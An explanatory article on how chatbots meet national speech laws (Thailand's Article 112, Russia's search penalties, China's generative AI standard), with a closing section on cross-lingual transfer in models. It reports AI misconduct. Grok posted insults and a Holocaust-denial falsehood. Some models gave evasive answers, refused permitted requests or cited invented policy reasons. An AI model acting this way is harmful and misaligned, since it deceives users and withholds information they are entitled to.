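# Language models and local restrictions on information: when an answer in a user's language conflicts with the law or norms of the user's country

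## How a chatbot's answer can conflict with local law

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns it has learned from an enormous body of writing. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a service that lets the public use such a model. The companies behind the best-known chatbots train them on text from many countries and offer them in many countries, but laws on what people may say, publish or read differ from country to country. A chatbot can therefore give someone, in their own language, information that their country's government blocks or punishes people for spreading. Companies, governments and human rights bodies disagree about what a chatbot should do in such cases.

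### A question from Bangkok

Suppose a user in Bangkok asks a chatbot, in Thai, what criticisms people have made of the Thai monarchy. The user wants a report of other people's views, like one in an encyclopedia article on any monarchy.

Criticisms of Thailand's monarchy are on record, partly because courts have jailed people for voicing them. *The unsayable Q&A on Thailand's lèse-majesté* (2026), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), describes speeches that questioned the public money going to the monarchy, Parliament's changes to the law on crown property, and the King's alleged interference in amending the constitution. Activists also criticized the government for buying COVID-19 vaccines through Siam Bioscience, which the King indirectly owns. Others called for the repeal of Article 112 of the Criminal Code, the country's lèse-majesté law, which prohibits insulting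 royalty.

A model could have learned all this from several sources. Some are in Thai, including the case reports of the group Thai Lawyers for Human Rights. Others were published abroad in English, such as Paul Handley's book *The King Never Smiles*, which Thailand banned in January 2006, before Yale University Press published it that July. Thai news outlets have contributed less because most of them, fearing prosecution, report only official announcements about the palace. The chatbot may still be able to answer in Thai, because models can often use in one language what they learned from text in another, an ability known as cross-lingual transfer.

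Article 112 sets a prison term of three to 15 years for anyone who defames, insults or threatens the King, the Queen, the heir or the regent. Thai courts have read the article more widely than its wording, which does not appear to cover a list of attributed criticisms. In February 2026, according to FIDH, the activist Pimsiri Petchnamrob received two years and eight months for a speech that quoted a UN expert's view of the law. Another activist received four years for sharing two Facebook posts about the monarchy's budget, and a third defendant received two years for a single Facebook comment. From May 2014 to July 2026, the authorities prosecuted at least 461 people under the article, and at least 199 received prison sentences. *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker* (Saksornchai, 2026) reports a three-year sentence on appeal for Rukchanok Srinork, a member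 of parliament, over a social media post from 2021. Anyone, including a hostile stranger, can file the complaint that leads to a prosecution.

All these defendants had spoken or posted where others could hear or read them. The user in Bangkok has only asked a question, and no one else has seen the answer. It is uncertain how much protection that gives. Khaosod English's *Thai Singer's Scandal Case Sparks Fresh Debate on Thailand's 112 Law* (2025) describes a singer who feared prison after threats of an Article 112 case over private chats on the messaging app LINE, but the threats came from a personal quarrel and no court had ruled on the matter. The risk is clearer if the user pastes the chatbot's answer into a Facebook post, which is very close to what courts have already punished.

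The company that runs the chatbot faces a different legal risk, which is a court order to remove content. Under rules that took effect on 18 July 2026, Thai officials can ask a court to order the urgent removal of online content that defames, mocks, satirizes or devalues the monarchy. In *Thailand Introduces Expedited Takedown Rules for Online Content* (2026), the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins warns platforms and online service providers to expect many more orders. Two Thai legal groups challenged the rules in an administrative lawsuit that October, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Burnishing loyalist-royalist credentials?* (2026). A platform can obey such an order by deleting a post, but it is less clear what a chatbot company would delete, since the chatbot composes a new answer each time a user asks.

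### The possible replies

The chatbot can answer in full, setting out each criticism, who made it and how defenders of the monarchy respond. It can also give the same answer with a warning, which may be the most useful part for this user, that repeating some of these points in public can lead to prison in Thailand.

An evasive answer leaves out the requested content without indicating that it has done so. For example, a user who asks for criticisms of the monarchy gets several paragraphs on its place in national life, or a remark that opinions differ. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, an audit of 15 models, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) call this soft moderation. The term covers replies to a different question, vague or partial answers, changes of subject, false information and excessive disclaimers. A legal warning can therefore become evasive if it is long enough to obscure the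 facts.

A chatbot may openly refuse a request and cite a country's law. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by the social media company Meta, reports one such refusal. When the Board asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, the model replied that it could not criticize the King or violate lèse-majesté laws. The Board sent the request in English from an Australian internet address, so the exchange doesn't show how the model would respond to a Thai speaker in Bangkok.

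That reply mentions a law, but it is still a plain refusal. A refusal with a restriction notice states that the service has left something out, what kind of information it is, and which rule required the omission. A model's stated reasons for refusing can be wrong, because it generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. In the Board's tests, some models' replies cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III. A proper notice therefore has to be based on the company's knowledge of its own rules. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits to such notices in ChatGPT. When the law requires an omission, each affected response will state the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the content. OpenAI adds that local adaptation may alter language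 or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. The two commitments are consistent only if a legally required omission, once disclosed, does not count as a change of substance.

An evasive answer serves the user worst of all these replies, because someone who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. It is also the hardest to count, and researchers differ on which evasive answers to class as refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals and excludes omission and selective framing. The Oversight Board labelled some evasive answers as refusals, such as a "satirical" poem that contained no criticism. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

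### Bans, norms and pressure

Thailand is an example of a restrictive information environment, meaning a country where the state blocks, punishes or steers access to a substantial range of political, religious or social information. A harsh law alone does not put a country in this category. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, and in many of them the authorities rarely enforce provisions that protect officials or rulers. The Board put Britain and Japan, both monarchies, among its permissive cases.

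Freedom House's *Thailand*, part of the American organization's 2025 survey of internet freedom, shows how enforcement adds to the risk for users. Thailand scored 39 out of 100. It did fairly well on internet access, with 17 points out of 25, and badly on violations of users' rights, with 8 out of 40. It got no points on whether individuals are penalized for what they do online, so the typical Thai user has strong reasons to be careful there.

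Three kinds of constraint can apply to an answer in such a country, and they call for different responses from a company. Article 112 is a legal ban, with a text, a penalty and courts that apply it, whereas a social norm has none of these. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a collection of test prompts for Southeast Asia, includes a request for rude ways to scold subordinates, which its Thai annotators judged harmful although it need not break any law. People also disagree about the norms they hold. Annotators for the Burmese part of the collection saw no harm in a newsletter telling readers that they may touch Buddhist monks without permission, while an automatic safety filter flagged it.

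Officials apply informal pressure when they try to get content removed without invoking a law. In November 2023 the public broadcaster Thai PBS took down an interview with Taiwan's foreign minister. According to Freedom House, the Chinese embassy and a Thai Senate committee had been pressing the broadcaster to respect the "One China" policy, under which Taiwan belongs to China. A formal request, by contrast, names a legal ground that a company can examine and contest.

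AI developers do not always separate legal restrictions from social norms. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai. It classifies prompts about the monarchy as socio-cultural harm, along with "misbehavior" prompts that violate a government guide to Thai manners. Although the two topics share a heading, the public release includes the etiquette prompts and omits the 65 on the monarchy, to comply with Thai regulations.

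Prasartthai (2025), in *AI and Forbidden Knowledge in the Context of Thailand*, interprets chatbots' caution about the monarchy as respect for Thai values and a basis for public trust. The Oversight Board, by contrast, considers that such refusals could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". Prasartthai's evidence is thin because it consists of nine English prompts that mostly asked three chatbots to describe their own limits. Even with better prompts, nobody could tell how much of the public's silence about the monarchy comes from reverence and how much from fear, because open criticism can bring 15 years in prison.

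### Why language is not jurisdiction

Four facts about a conversation are easy to confuse, but each can change separately in the Bangkok case. If the user repeats the question in English, only the prompt language changes. If the user flies to Melbourne and asks again in Thai, only the user location changes, and with it the police force that could act against the user. Asking about the British monarchy instead of the Thai one changes the subject country. Putting the original question to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, instead of ChatGPT changes the developer's home country. Lijffijt, De Bie and colleagues (2025) compared models from Western countries, China and Russia and found that the models' political omissions mostly suited the developer's domestic audience.

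A Persian speaker in Los Angeles and an English speaker in Tehran might both ask about the protests of January 2026, when Iranian authorities killed thousands of people. Only the Persian prompt suggests a link to Iran, although the English speaker is the one Iranian police can reach. A service that treated Persian as a sign of Iranian jurisdiction would restrict the user in California, whom Iranian law does not bind there, and would fail to identify the user in Tehran. The first error is a form of over-compliance, which means restricting more content or more people than the law requires.

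A user's location is a better guide to jurisdiction than their language, but a service can detect only where the user appears to be. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Frankfurt by routing their traffic through Germany.

The four variables are distinct, but in practice one can determine another. When Lipphardt and colleagues tried eight online models through a connection in Iran, only DeepSeek replied. The other seven were American, and their companies were geo-blocking Iran, meaning they withheld service from users who appeared to be there. For the English speaker in Tehran, location therefore determined the developer's home country. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports a 2026 shutdown that cut most Iranians off from the internet for about 88 days, leaving them without even DeepSeek's online model.

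### What stands between the question and the answer

A company's own chatbot is one product built on a language model. The same model may also run a bank's help desk and an independent developer's writing app, and each product can add its own restrictions.

The model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, in which the developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. If that collection contains criticisms of the Thai monarchy, the model can learn them at this stage. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model using sample replies and ratings of its own replies, which makes it useful as an assistant and also shapes what it declines to do. A developer who never thought about Thailand could still produce a model that avoids discussing the King, for instance by rewarding caution about political leaders in general.

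Other controls operate only when someone uses the service. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The operator could add a line telling the model to avoid Thai royalty and delete it the next day. Input and output filters are separate programs that check the user's question and the model's reply. *Typhoon 2* (2024), which presents a family of Thai models, describes a filter that checks both. Its developers had a language model write texts on sensitive topics and score each from 1 to 10 for harm, then trained a small classifier to flag those that scored above 5. The monarchy was the largest of the specifically Thai topics, on a list that also included gambling, cannabis, student protests and censorship. The filter returns only "harmful" or "unharmful", so its output doesn't show whether a text broke a law, offended custom or merely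 touched on a political dispute.

Many chatbots also search the internet while answering and pass what they find to the model, a process called web retrieval. The reply then depends on that day's search results as well as on what the model learned in training.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The company's system prompt and filters stay on its own servers. But a downloaded model keeps the behavior it learned in post-training, so it may still refuse the question from Bangkok.

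These layers make a chatbot's restrictions harder to see than those of older services. A search engine ranks existing pages, so a researcher can repeat a query and notice which ones have disappeared. A social platform can count the posts it hides. FIDH cites Meta's own figure of at least 12,030 items restricted in the second half of 2025 after Thai government requests under Article 112. A chatbot composes each answer for one reader, so there is no earlier page for anyone to find missing, and only the person who asked sees a refusal. By contrast, when the Thai printer of the *International New York Times* dropped monarchy-related material in December 2015, the opinion page had blank spaces, and readers across the country could see that something had been removed.

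## What local laws and norms forbid, and how governments enforce them

Most laws that a chatbot's answer can break predate chatbots. Legislators wrote them for people who speak, print or post, and courts are still working out how they apply to text that a program generates. China is the main exception, because it has rules specifically for generative AI. Russia has begun to write such rules too, but so far they put firm duties on fewer companies.

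### What the restrictions protect

Laws of this kind protect things as different as a president's dignity and the outline of a national map.

| What the law protects | Example | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Turkey: Penal Code, Article 299 | Insulting the president | Four years in prison |
| Religion | Pakistan: Penal Code, Section 295-C | Derogatory remarks about the Prophet Muhammad | Death |
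| Public morals | Russia: Code of Administrative Offences, Article 6.21 | "Propaganda" for same-sex relationships or gender transition | Fine of 400,000 rubles for a person, 5 million for a company |
| Security | Russia: the same code, Article 13.53 | Deliberately searching for and opening "extremist" material | Fine of 5,000 rubles |
| Official history | China: Criminal Law, Article 299-1 | Insulting or slandering heroes and martyrs | Three years in prison |
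| Borders | India: Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961 | Publishing a map of India that departs from the official survey | Six months in prison |
| The record of the Holocaust | France: Press Law of 1881, Article 24 bis | Publicly denying the Nazi crimes judged at Nuremberg | One year in prison and a fine of €45,000 |

How much a chatbot can explain depends largely on whether people may report a view without endorsing it. A user in Paris can lawfully learn what Holocaust deniers claim and why historians reject it, because the offence is denial. Pakistan's Section 295-C covers insinuation and indirect remarks as well as open insults, and Pakistani newspapers usually report blasphemy cases without repeating the words at issue. Thai courts have punished quotation too, as when they sentenced the activist who quoted a UN expert.

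Courts can also treat a factual claim as an insult. In 2021 a court in Nanjing sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison for posts suggesting that more Chinese soldiers had died in a border clash with India than the four officially reported. A model that answers in Chinese with foreign estimates of the death toll repeats much of what Qiu was imprisoned for posting.

France also protects one account of the past by law, but a court established that account from evidence. The French ban covers denial of specified crimes, while the Chinese article covers disrespect toward a whole class of national heroes. These differences matter under international human rights law, which allows limits on speech only if they are clear and necessary and serve a legitimate aim.

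Governments can move a subject from one kind of restriction to another. Russia first restricted information about same-sex relationships on moral grounds, and Georgia and Kazakhstan have since adopted similar bans. In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court labelled the "international LGBT movement" extremist, which also brought the subject under security law. Russia's morals law punishes people who spread information, but its law on extremist material now also applies to people who look for it.

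Countries that dispute a border can have conflicting laws about it. India's official map shows all of Kashmir as Indian and Pakistan's does not, so no single map can satisfy both governments. Indian law allows up to three years in prison for questioning the country's frontiers, in words or on a map, in a way likely to harm its security.

### Who has to obey

Most of these laws apply to whoever makes a statement public, not to someone who only asks a question. Some newer rules cover users directly. China's rules on generative AI apply to using such services as well as providing them. In September 2025, the media regulator of the United Arab Emirates warned that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval breaks its content standards.

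A chatbot company's liability depends on whether a court regards it as an author or as a carrier of other people's words. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects carriers if they follow the government's due diligence rules. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own product generated the text.

A government that cannot enforce its rules against a company can have network operators block the company's service. In February 2023 Pakistan's telecommunications regulator had Wikipedia blocked for about three days over material it considered sacrilegious. Such blocks apply to connections inside the country, whatever language the user writes in.

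Governments also control information through app stores. In the summer of 2023, shortly before China's AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a Chinese licence. In July 2024 it removed VPN apps from its Russian store at the request of Russia's internet regulator. The store a customer sees depends on the country of their account, so someone with a Chinese account still sees the Chinese store while on holiday in Australia.

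### Punishing the search itself

Russia's Article 13.53 is unusual because it applies to the reader. Meduza's *Putin signs law penalizing online searches for content deemed extremist* (2025) gives the fine as 3,000 to 5,000 rubles, about $37 to $62, starting on 1 September 2025, and notes that searches through a VPN also count. OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group, published draft wording that covers "searching for knowingly extremist materials and gaining access to them". Under that wording, a person commits an offence only if they search for the material, open it and know what it is. ADVANT Beiten's *Liability to Be Introduced for Online Information Searches in Russia* (2025), a law firm's briefing, adds that the article applies to individuals, including foreigners in Russia, but not to companies.

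Internet users in Russia have difficulty knowing what to avoid. According to the press-freedom group CPJ, the authorities keep a list of more than 5,400 banned materials, and the bill also covered unlisted content that calls for or justifies extremist activity. The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, reports that the memoir of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny has been on the list since July 2025. International IDEA's *New law penalizes ‘extremist’ internet searches* (2025) describes a definition broad enough to include fiction about same-sex relationships and the work of independent media. The Sun's *Russia fines internet users for searching extremist content online* reports that users could be fined merely for browsing information about Navalny.

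It is also unclear how the police would prove intent. Senator Artem Sheykin, who defended the amendments, could not say how officials would tell a deliberate search from an accidental one, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Even Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, asked how she would now investigate people the state had declared extremist.

The evidence is easier to obtain because search engines, telecom operators and the managers of Wi-Fi hotspots must secretly pass data to the police, according to the group Network Freedoms, cited in JURIST's *New Russia anti-extremism amendments spark concerns over increased crackdown on dissent*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Case Under Law Punishing Online Searches for 'Extremist' Content* (2025) reports that the first known case began when an internet provider reported Sergei Glukhikh, a 20-year-old customer from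 Kamensk-Uralsky, to the Federal Security Service (FSB). His lawyer said Glukhikh had come across the material by chance.

How the article applies to chatbots is uncertain. Suppose a user in Yekaterinburg asks one to summarize Navalny's memoir. The summary is not the listed book, though a prosecutor might argue that it justifies extremism. If the chatbot searches the web, the service opens the page and the user may never see it. An internet provider can usually see that a customer has connected to a chatbot, but encryption hides what the customer typed. The chatbot company can see the text, and the Russian police could get it more easily from Yandex, which runs both a search engine and a chatbot in Russia, than from a company in California.

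Other countries also punish reading. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that Belarusian authorities routinely prosecute people who subscribe to opposition sources labelled extremist. Britain has a narrower offence. Since 2019, people who view online information likely to be useful to a terrorist can face up to 15 years in prison, unless they have a reasonable excuse such as journalism or academic research. France made it an offence to habitually visit terrorist websites, but its Constitutional Council struck down the law in February 2017 and a revised version that December.

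### China's rules, from filing to refusal rates

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that only develop or use the technology internally. The measures apply regardless of a service's language, so they cover an English-language chatbot for the public in Shanghai but not a Chinese-language one offered only in Toronto.

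Article 4 requires services and their users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or spreads "fake and harmful information". Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of the content their services generate. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must also act against them, keep records and report them.

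Article 17 also requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Companies that run their own models file nationally, while those that only connect an app to a filed model register with a local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had filed and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of filings. This was up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Each app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so users can at least find out that a service has been through the Chinese process.

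A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), explains how to test a model, which the measures do not. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction links it to filing and registration. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The standard's American translators doubt that officials can enforce the strictest parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

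The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight violations of the core socialist values, and the second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongs, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the text it has collected, partly with a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it should update every week. A developer that uses foreign data, including data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. This could reduce what a model learns about China from foreign sources, though the standard sets no ratio.

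The developer then tests the model with three banks of questions, which it updates monthly. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of its questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the second bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the third.

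The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer most of them without producing prohibited content, and another clause calls for answers that fit "mainstream perception". These requirements favor a reply that gives the approved account or leaves out the difficult part. The standard requires services to publish their general limitations, but that clause does not require them to tell users what a particular answer has left out.

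Two technical requirements affect people outside China. The question banks must cover every language the service supports, so a Chinese chatbot that offers Thai needs test questions in Thai. The 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. A company that relied only on an outside filter would fail, so it has a reason to build the restrictions into the model. If it later publishes the weights, users abroad may download those restrictions too.

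The rules also apply to services that run a model on a phone. The standard requires these services to check output against a keyword list on the device and to keep logs that the phone can upload when it reconnects. Three of the 133 services that filed in September and October 2026 run on phones.

Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws have no suitable provision, Article 21 of the measures allows officials to issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a chatbot offered from abroad does not comply, Article 20 allows the internet regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, a phrase broad enough to include blocking.

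### Russia's test of values

Russia's law on large AI models took effect on 1 September 2026. It applies to general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, a threshold that many models small enough to run on a laptop exceed. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which developers whose models qualify as "sovereign" or "national" can expect state support and perhaps protected markets in return for accepting conditions on ownership, data and content.

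The conditions apply from 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The Russian state or Russian citizens without a second nationality must control the developer. The model must run in Russian-owned data centers in Russia and comply with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A developer that doesn't seek either status does not have to meet the values requirement. China's filing rule, by contrast, applies to any service that could influence public opinion.

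As of early October the government had not decided how to test a model's values. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe a draft that the digital ministry is working on with the FSB and another security agency. Under the draft, developers would disclose their filtering mechanisms, and accredited laboratories would question the model and try to get around its safeguards. The ministry would make the final decision. A presidential decree already lists the values, and the plan is to turn that list into a benchmark.

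Many of the models that might take this test are built partly on Chinese models. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro on weights from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and T-Bank's models also build on Qwen. A "national" model may use such open-source components. A Russian chatbot could therefore combine restrictions from the Russian and Chinese governments, and its users could not easily tell which was behind a given refusal.

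The law may also apply to foreign developers, since it covers models available to users in Russia. Members of the State Duma have denied that it bans foreign services, as reported in Moskva 24's *В Госдуме заявили, что закон об ИИ не запрещает использование зарубежных платформ* (2026).

### Actions against particular answers

On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court issued the first order of its kind, blocking access to some content from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. In reply to questions in Turkish, it had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities relied on laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. They identified about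 50 posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara. The telecommunications authority carried out the order.

Grok remained available in Turkey after the order. Turkey's transport minister said there was no total ban yet and that the government would impose one if necessary, although Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan* described a full ban. A statement on Grok's account promised to remove "inappropriate posts" and said xAI had taken action against hate speech.

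In September a court went further and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* gives the legal basis as Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which permits restrictions for national security and public order. Despite its headline, bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* reported that nobody had yet applied the order and the account was still reachable.

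In another order, a Turkish court blocked posts by Grok and 177 news reports, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. The order followed public questions about stock market activity involving Batuhan Mumcu, a senior figure in the culture ministry, and Neslihan Mumcu. This case is closer to the question from Bangkok than the July case was, because Grok's posts were part of a public discussion of officials' conduct.

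India's dispute over Gemini concerned a report of other people's views. In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot, in English, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that some experts had described some of his policies as fascist, and it gave more cautious answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said on X that the answer violated the due diligence rules for internet intermediaries and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

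The Indian government followed this with a general advisory on 1 March, telling platforms to get permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the Indian public. After protests from the industry, it withdrew that demand two weeks later and asked for warning labels instead. No court had to decide whether the answer was unlawful or whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary. Google nevertheless changed its product within days of one post by a minister, which was informal pressure even though the minister cited a rule.

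In November 2025 Grok falsely stated in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later wrote that this was wrong. Paris prosecutors added the statement to an investigation of X that they had opened earlier that year. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), police searched the company's Paris office in February 2026, and the investigation also covers sexualized images of women and children.

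Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that by 7 May investigating judges had taken over the case and the prosecutor was asking them to place Musk, his companies and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), in late August a senior Paris prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, was still calling, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The case also covers alleged manipulation of X's algorithms, so even a conviction might not settle whether a company is criminally liable when its chatbot denies the Holocaust.

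The Turkish and French cases are also poor guides to how governments might restrict private conversations, because Grok's answers were posts on a social network. Each post had its own address, so a court could list it and X could hide it from users in Turkey. Officials who objected to a private answer from ChatGPT could only block the whole service or demand that the company change the model. Either step would affect far more people and answers than an order against 50 posts.

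### Who speaks for a norm

Before a company can test a model against a norm, someone has to write the norm down. Russia's president has done so by decree, and the security services are helping to write a test based on it. Article 4 of China's measures requires respect for "social mores" without listing them, so developers have to guess what officials will find offensive. For the Thai and Burmese test sets, researchers chose small groups of annotators to make the judgment. Annotators are more likely than a ministry to reflect ordinary opinion, but they are also unelected, and taking a majority vote hides disagreement among them.

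Ahmadis in Pakistan consider themselves Muslims, but most Pakistani Muslims disagree. The constitution has classified Ahmadis as non-Muslims since 1974, and Section 298-C of the Penal Code makes it a crime for an Ahmadi to claim to be Muslim, punishable by up to three years in prison. If someone asks a chatbot in Urdu whether Ahmadis are Muslims, it would present the majority's view as fact by just answering "no" and ignore that view by just answering "yes". It can instead explain what Ahmadis believe about themselves, what their opponents believe and what the law provides. Section 298-C does not forbid that explanation because it applies only to Ahmadis.

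Private citizens sometimes enforce norms more harshly than courts do. In April 2017, a crowd at a university in Mardan, in northwestern Pakistan, killed the student Mashal Khan after rumors that he had posted blasphemous material online. Investigators found no evidence that he had. Even a lawful chatbot answer about religion can endanger a user in Pakistan if someone who considers it blasphemous sees it, so a warning that covers only the law may understate the risk.

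## How information crosses from one language to another inside a model

A chatbot can break a law on restricted information only if its model has that information. Text in the local language often contains little of it, because the same law has kept people from publishing it. Cross-lingual transfer can let the model answer in that language with information from foreign sources. But the local-language training text also contains the official account, sometimes in many copies, which affects the answer too.

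### From an English source to a Thai answer

Developers usually train one model on many languages together. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) analyzes FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. The matching English collection has more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining fits a single set of weights to all this text, without reserving part of the model for a particular language such as Thai. If a pattern learned from English also helps to predict Thai, the model tends to reuse it.

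Researchers can see this reuse inside a model, which processes text in successive layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models whose training text was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English. In the early and late layers, most internal features respond to a single language. In the middle layers, many respond to the same meaning in several languages, although prepositions and words like "the" mostly have separate features for each language.

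*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the test, the model had to give the opposites of words in several languages. Neurons that tracked a word's meaning were in the early and middle layers, while those that tracked the language were most common in the final layers. One neuron in the last layer responded to output in Chinese. In March 2025, Anthropic reported features shared between English, French and Chinese in its model Claude.

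Suppose a user asks in Thai who wrote *The King Never Smiles*, the banned biography of Thailand's king. Roughly speaking, the early layers turn the Thai tokens into a representation of the book. In the middle layers, the model can use that representation to retrieve the author's name, Paul Handley, even if it has seen the name only in English text. The final layers then produce the name in Thai script.

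Researchers disagree about whether the shared middle stage is English. Wendler and colleagues (2024) decoded the middle layers of Llama 2 models and often found English words, even when the prompt and the answer were both in other languages. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) favors a language-neutral space and treats sharing as a basic property of these models, not just a result of training on so much English. The models trained on only 20% English text also had shared middle layers, which supports that view.

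*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested models that each learned only one language. Researchers mathematically rotated the English model's internal representation of a country to fit another model, then inserted it there. In one test, this switched the second model's answer to the capital of the inserted country in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a representation in the model's own language and about 50% for random noise. Models of different languages may develop similar internal representations because the languages describe the same world.

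The dispute makes little practical difference for a user in Bangkok, because English is the largest source of outside information under either theory. It matters more that the sharing is incomplete. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages and finds that the mechanisms are partly shared, mostly between languages that mark agreement in similar ways.

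### Where transfer fails

Shared machinery doesn't guarantee that a fact learned in one language will be available in another. To measure whether it is, researchers have to rule out that the fact appeared in the model's training data in the second language, which is hard because companies rarely disclose that data. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, trained their own models instead. They took a small model trained only on English and code and continued its training on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. They then checked which of five versions of a Persian sentence, only one of them true, the model rated most likely.

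A model trained on the full Persian text chose the true version 46.6% of the time. A model trained on the text with facts deleted chose it 32.4% of the time, not far above the 26.0% for a model with no Persian training. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower accuracy, so the loss came from the missing facts. Some knowledge still crossed from English to Persian, since the model chose correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong.

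How often the model answered correctly in Persian depended heavily on how often English text mentioned the subject. Among facts it knew in English, the model correctly answered 41.5% of those about world-famous subjects in Persian, but only 25.0% of those about Iran and the Persian-speaking world, which is no better than the model without Persian training. A typical Iranian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, and a typical world-famous one appeared 196,000 times. Even on subjects with more than a million English mentions, the model got only about 51% right, compared with 82% for the model that was also trained on Persian text about them.

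Differences in script may add to the difficulty. Persian and Thai share no letters with English, so a name written in either looks entirely different from its English form. The test model had 572 million parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so its exact scores don't carry over to them. However, larger models have shown the same weakness. Oji and colleagues cite ECLeKTic, a 2025 test built on facts found in only one language's Wikipedia, in which larger models recalled more facts but were not much better at transferring them to other languages.

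Information also has to transfer from other languages into English. If a trial in Thailand was covered only in Thai, a model has to use what it learned in Thai to answer a foreign reader's questions in English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) studies this direction of transfer and notes that earlier work focused more on reasoning and linguistic skills than on facts.

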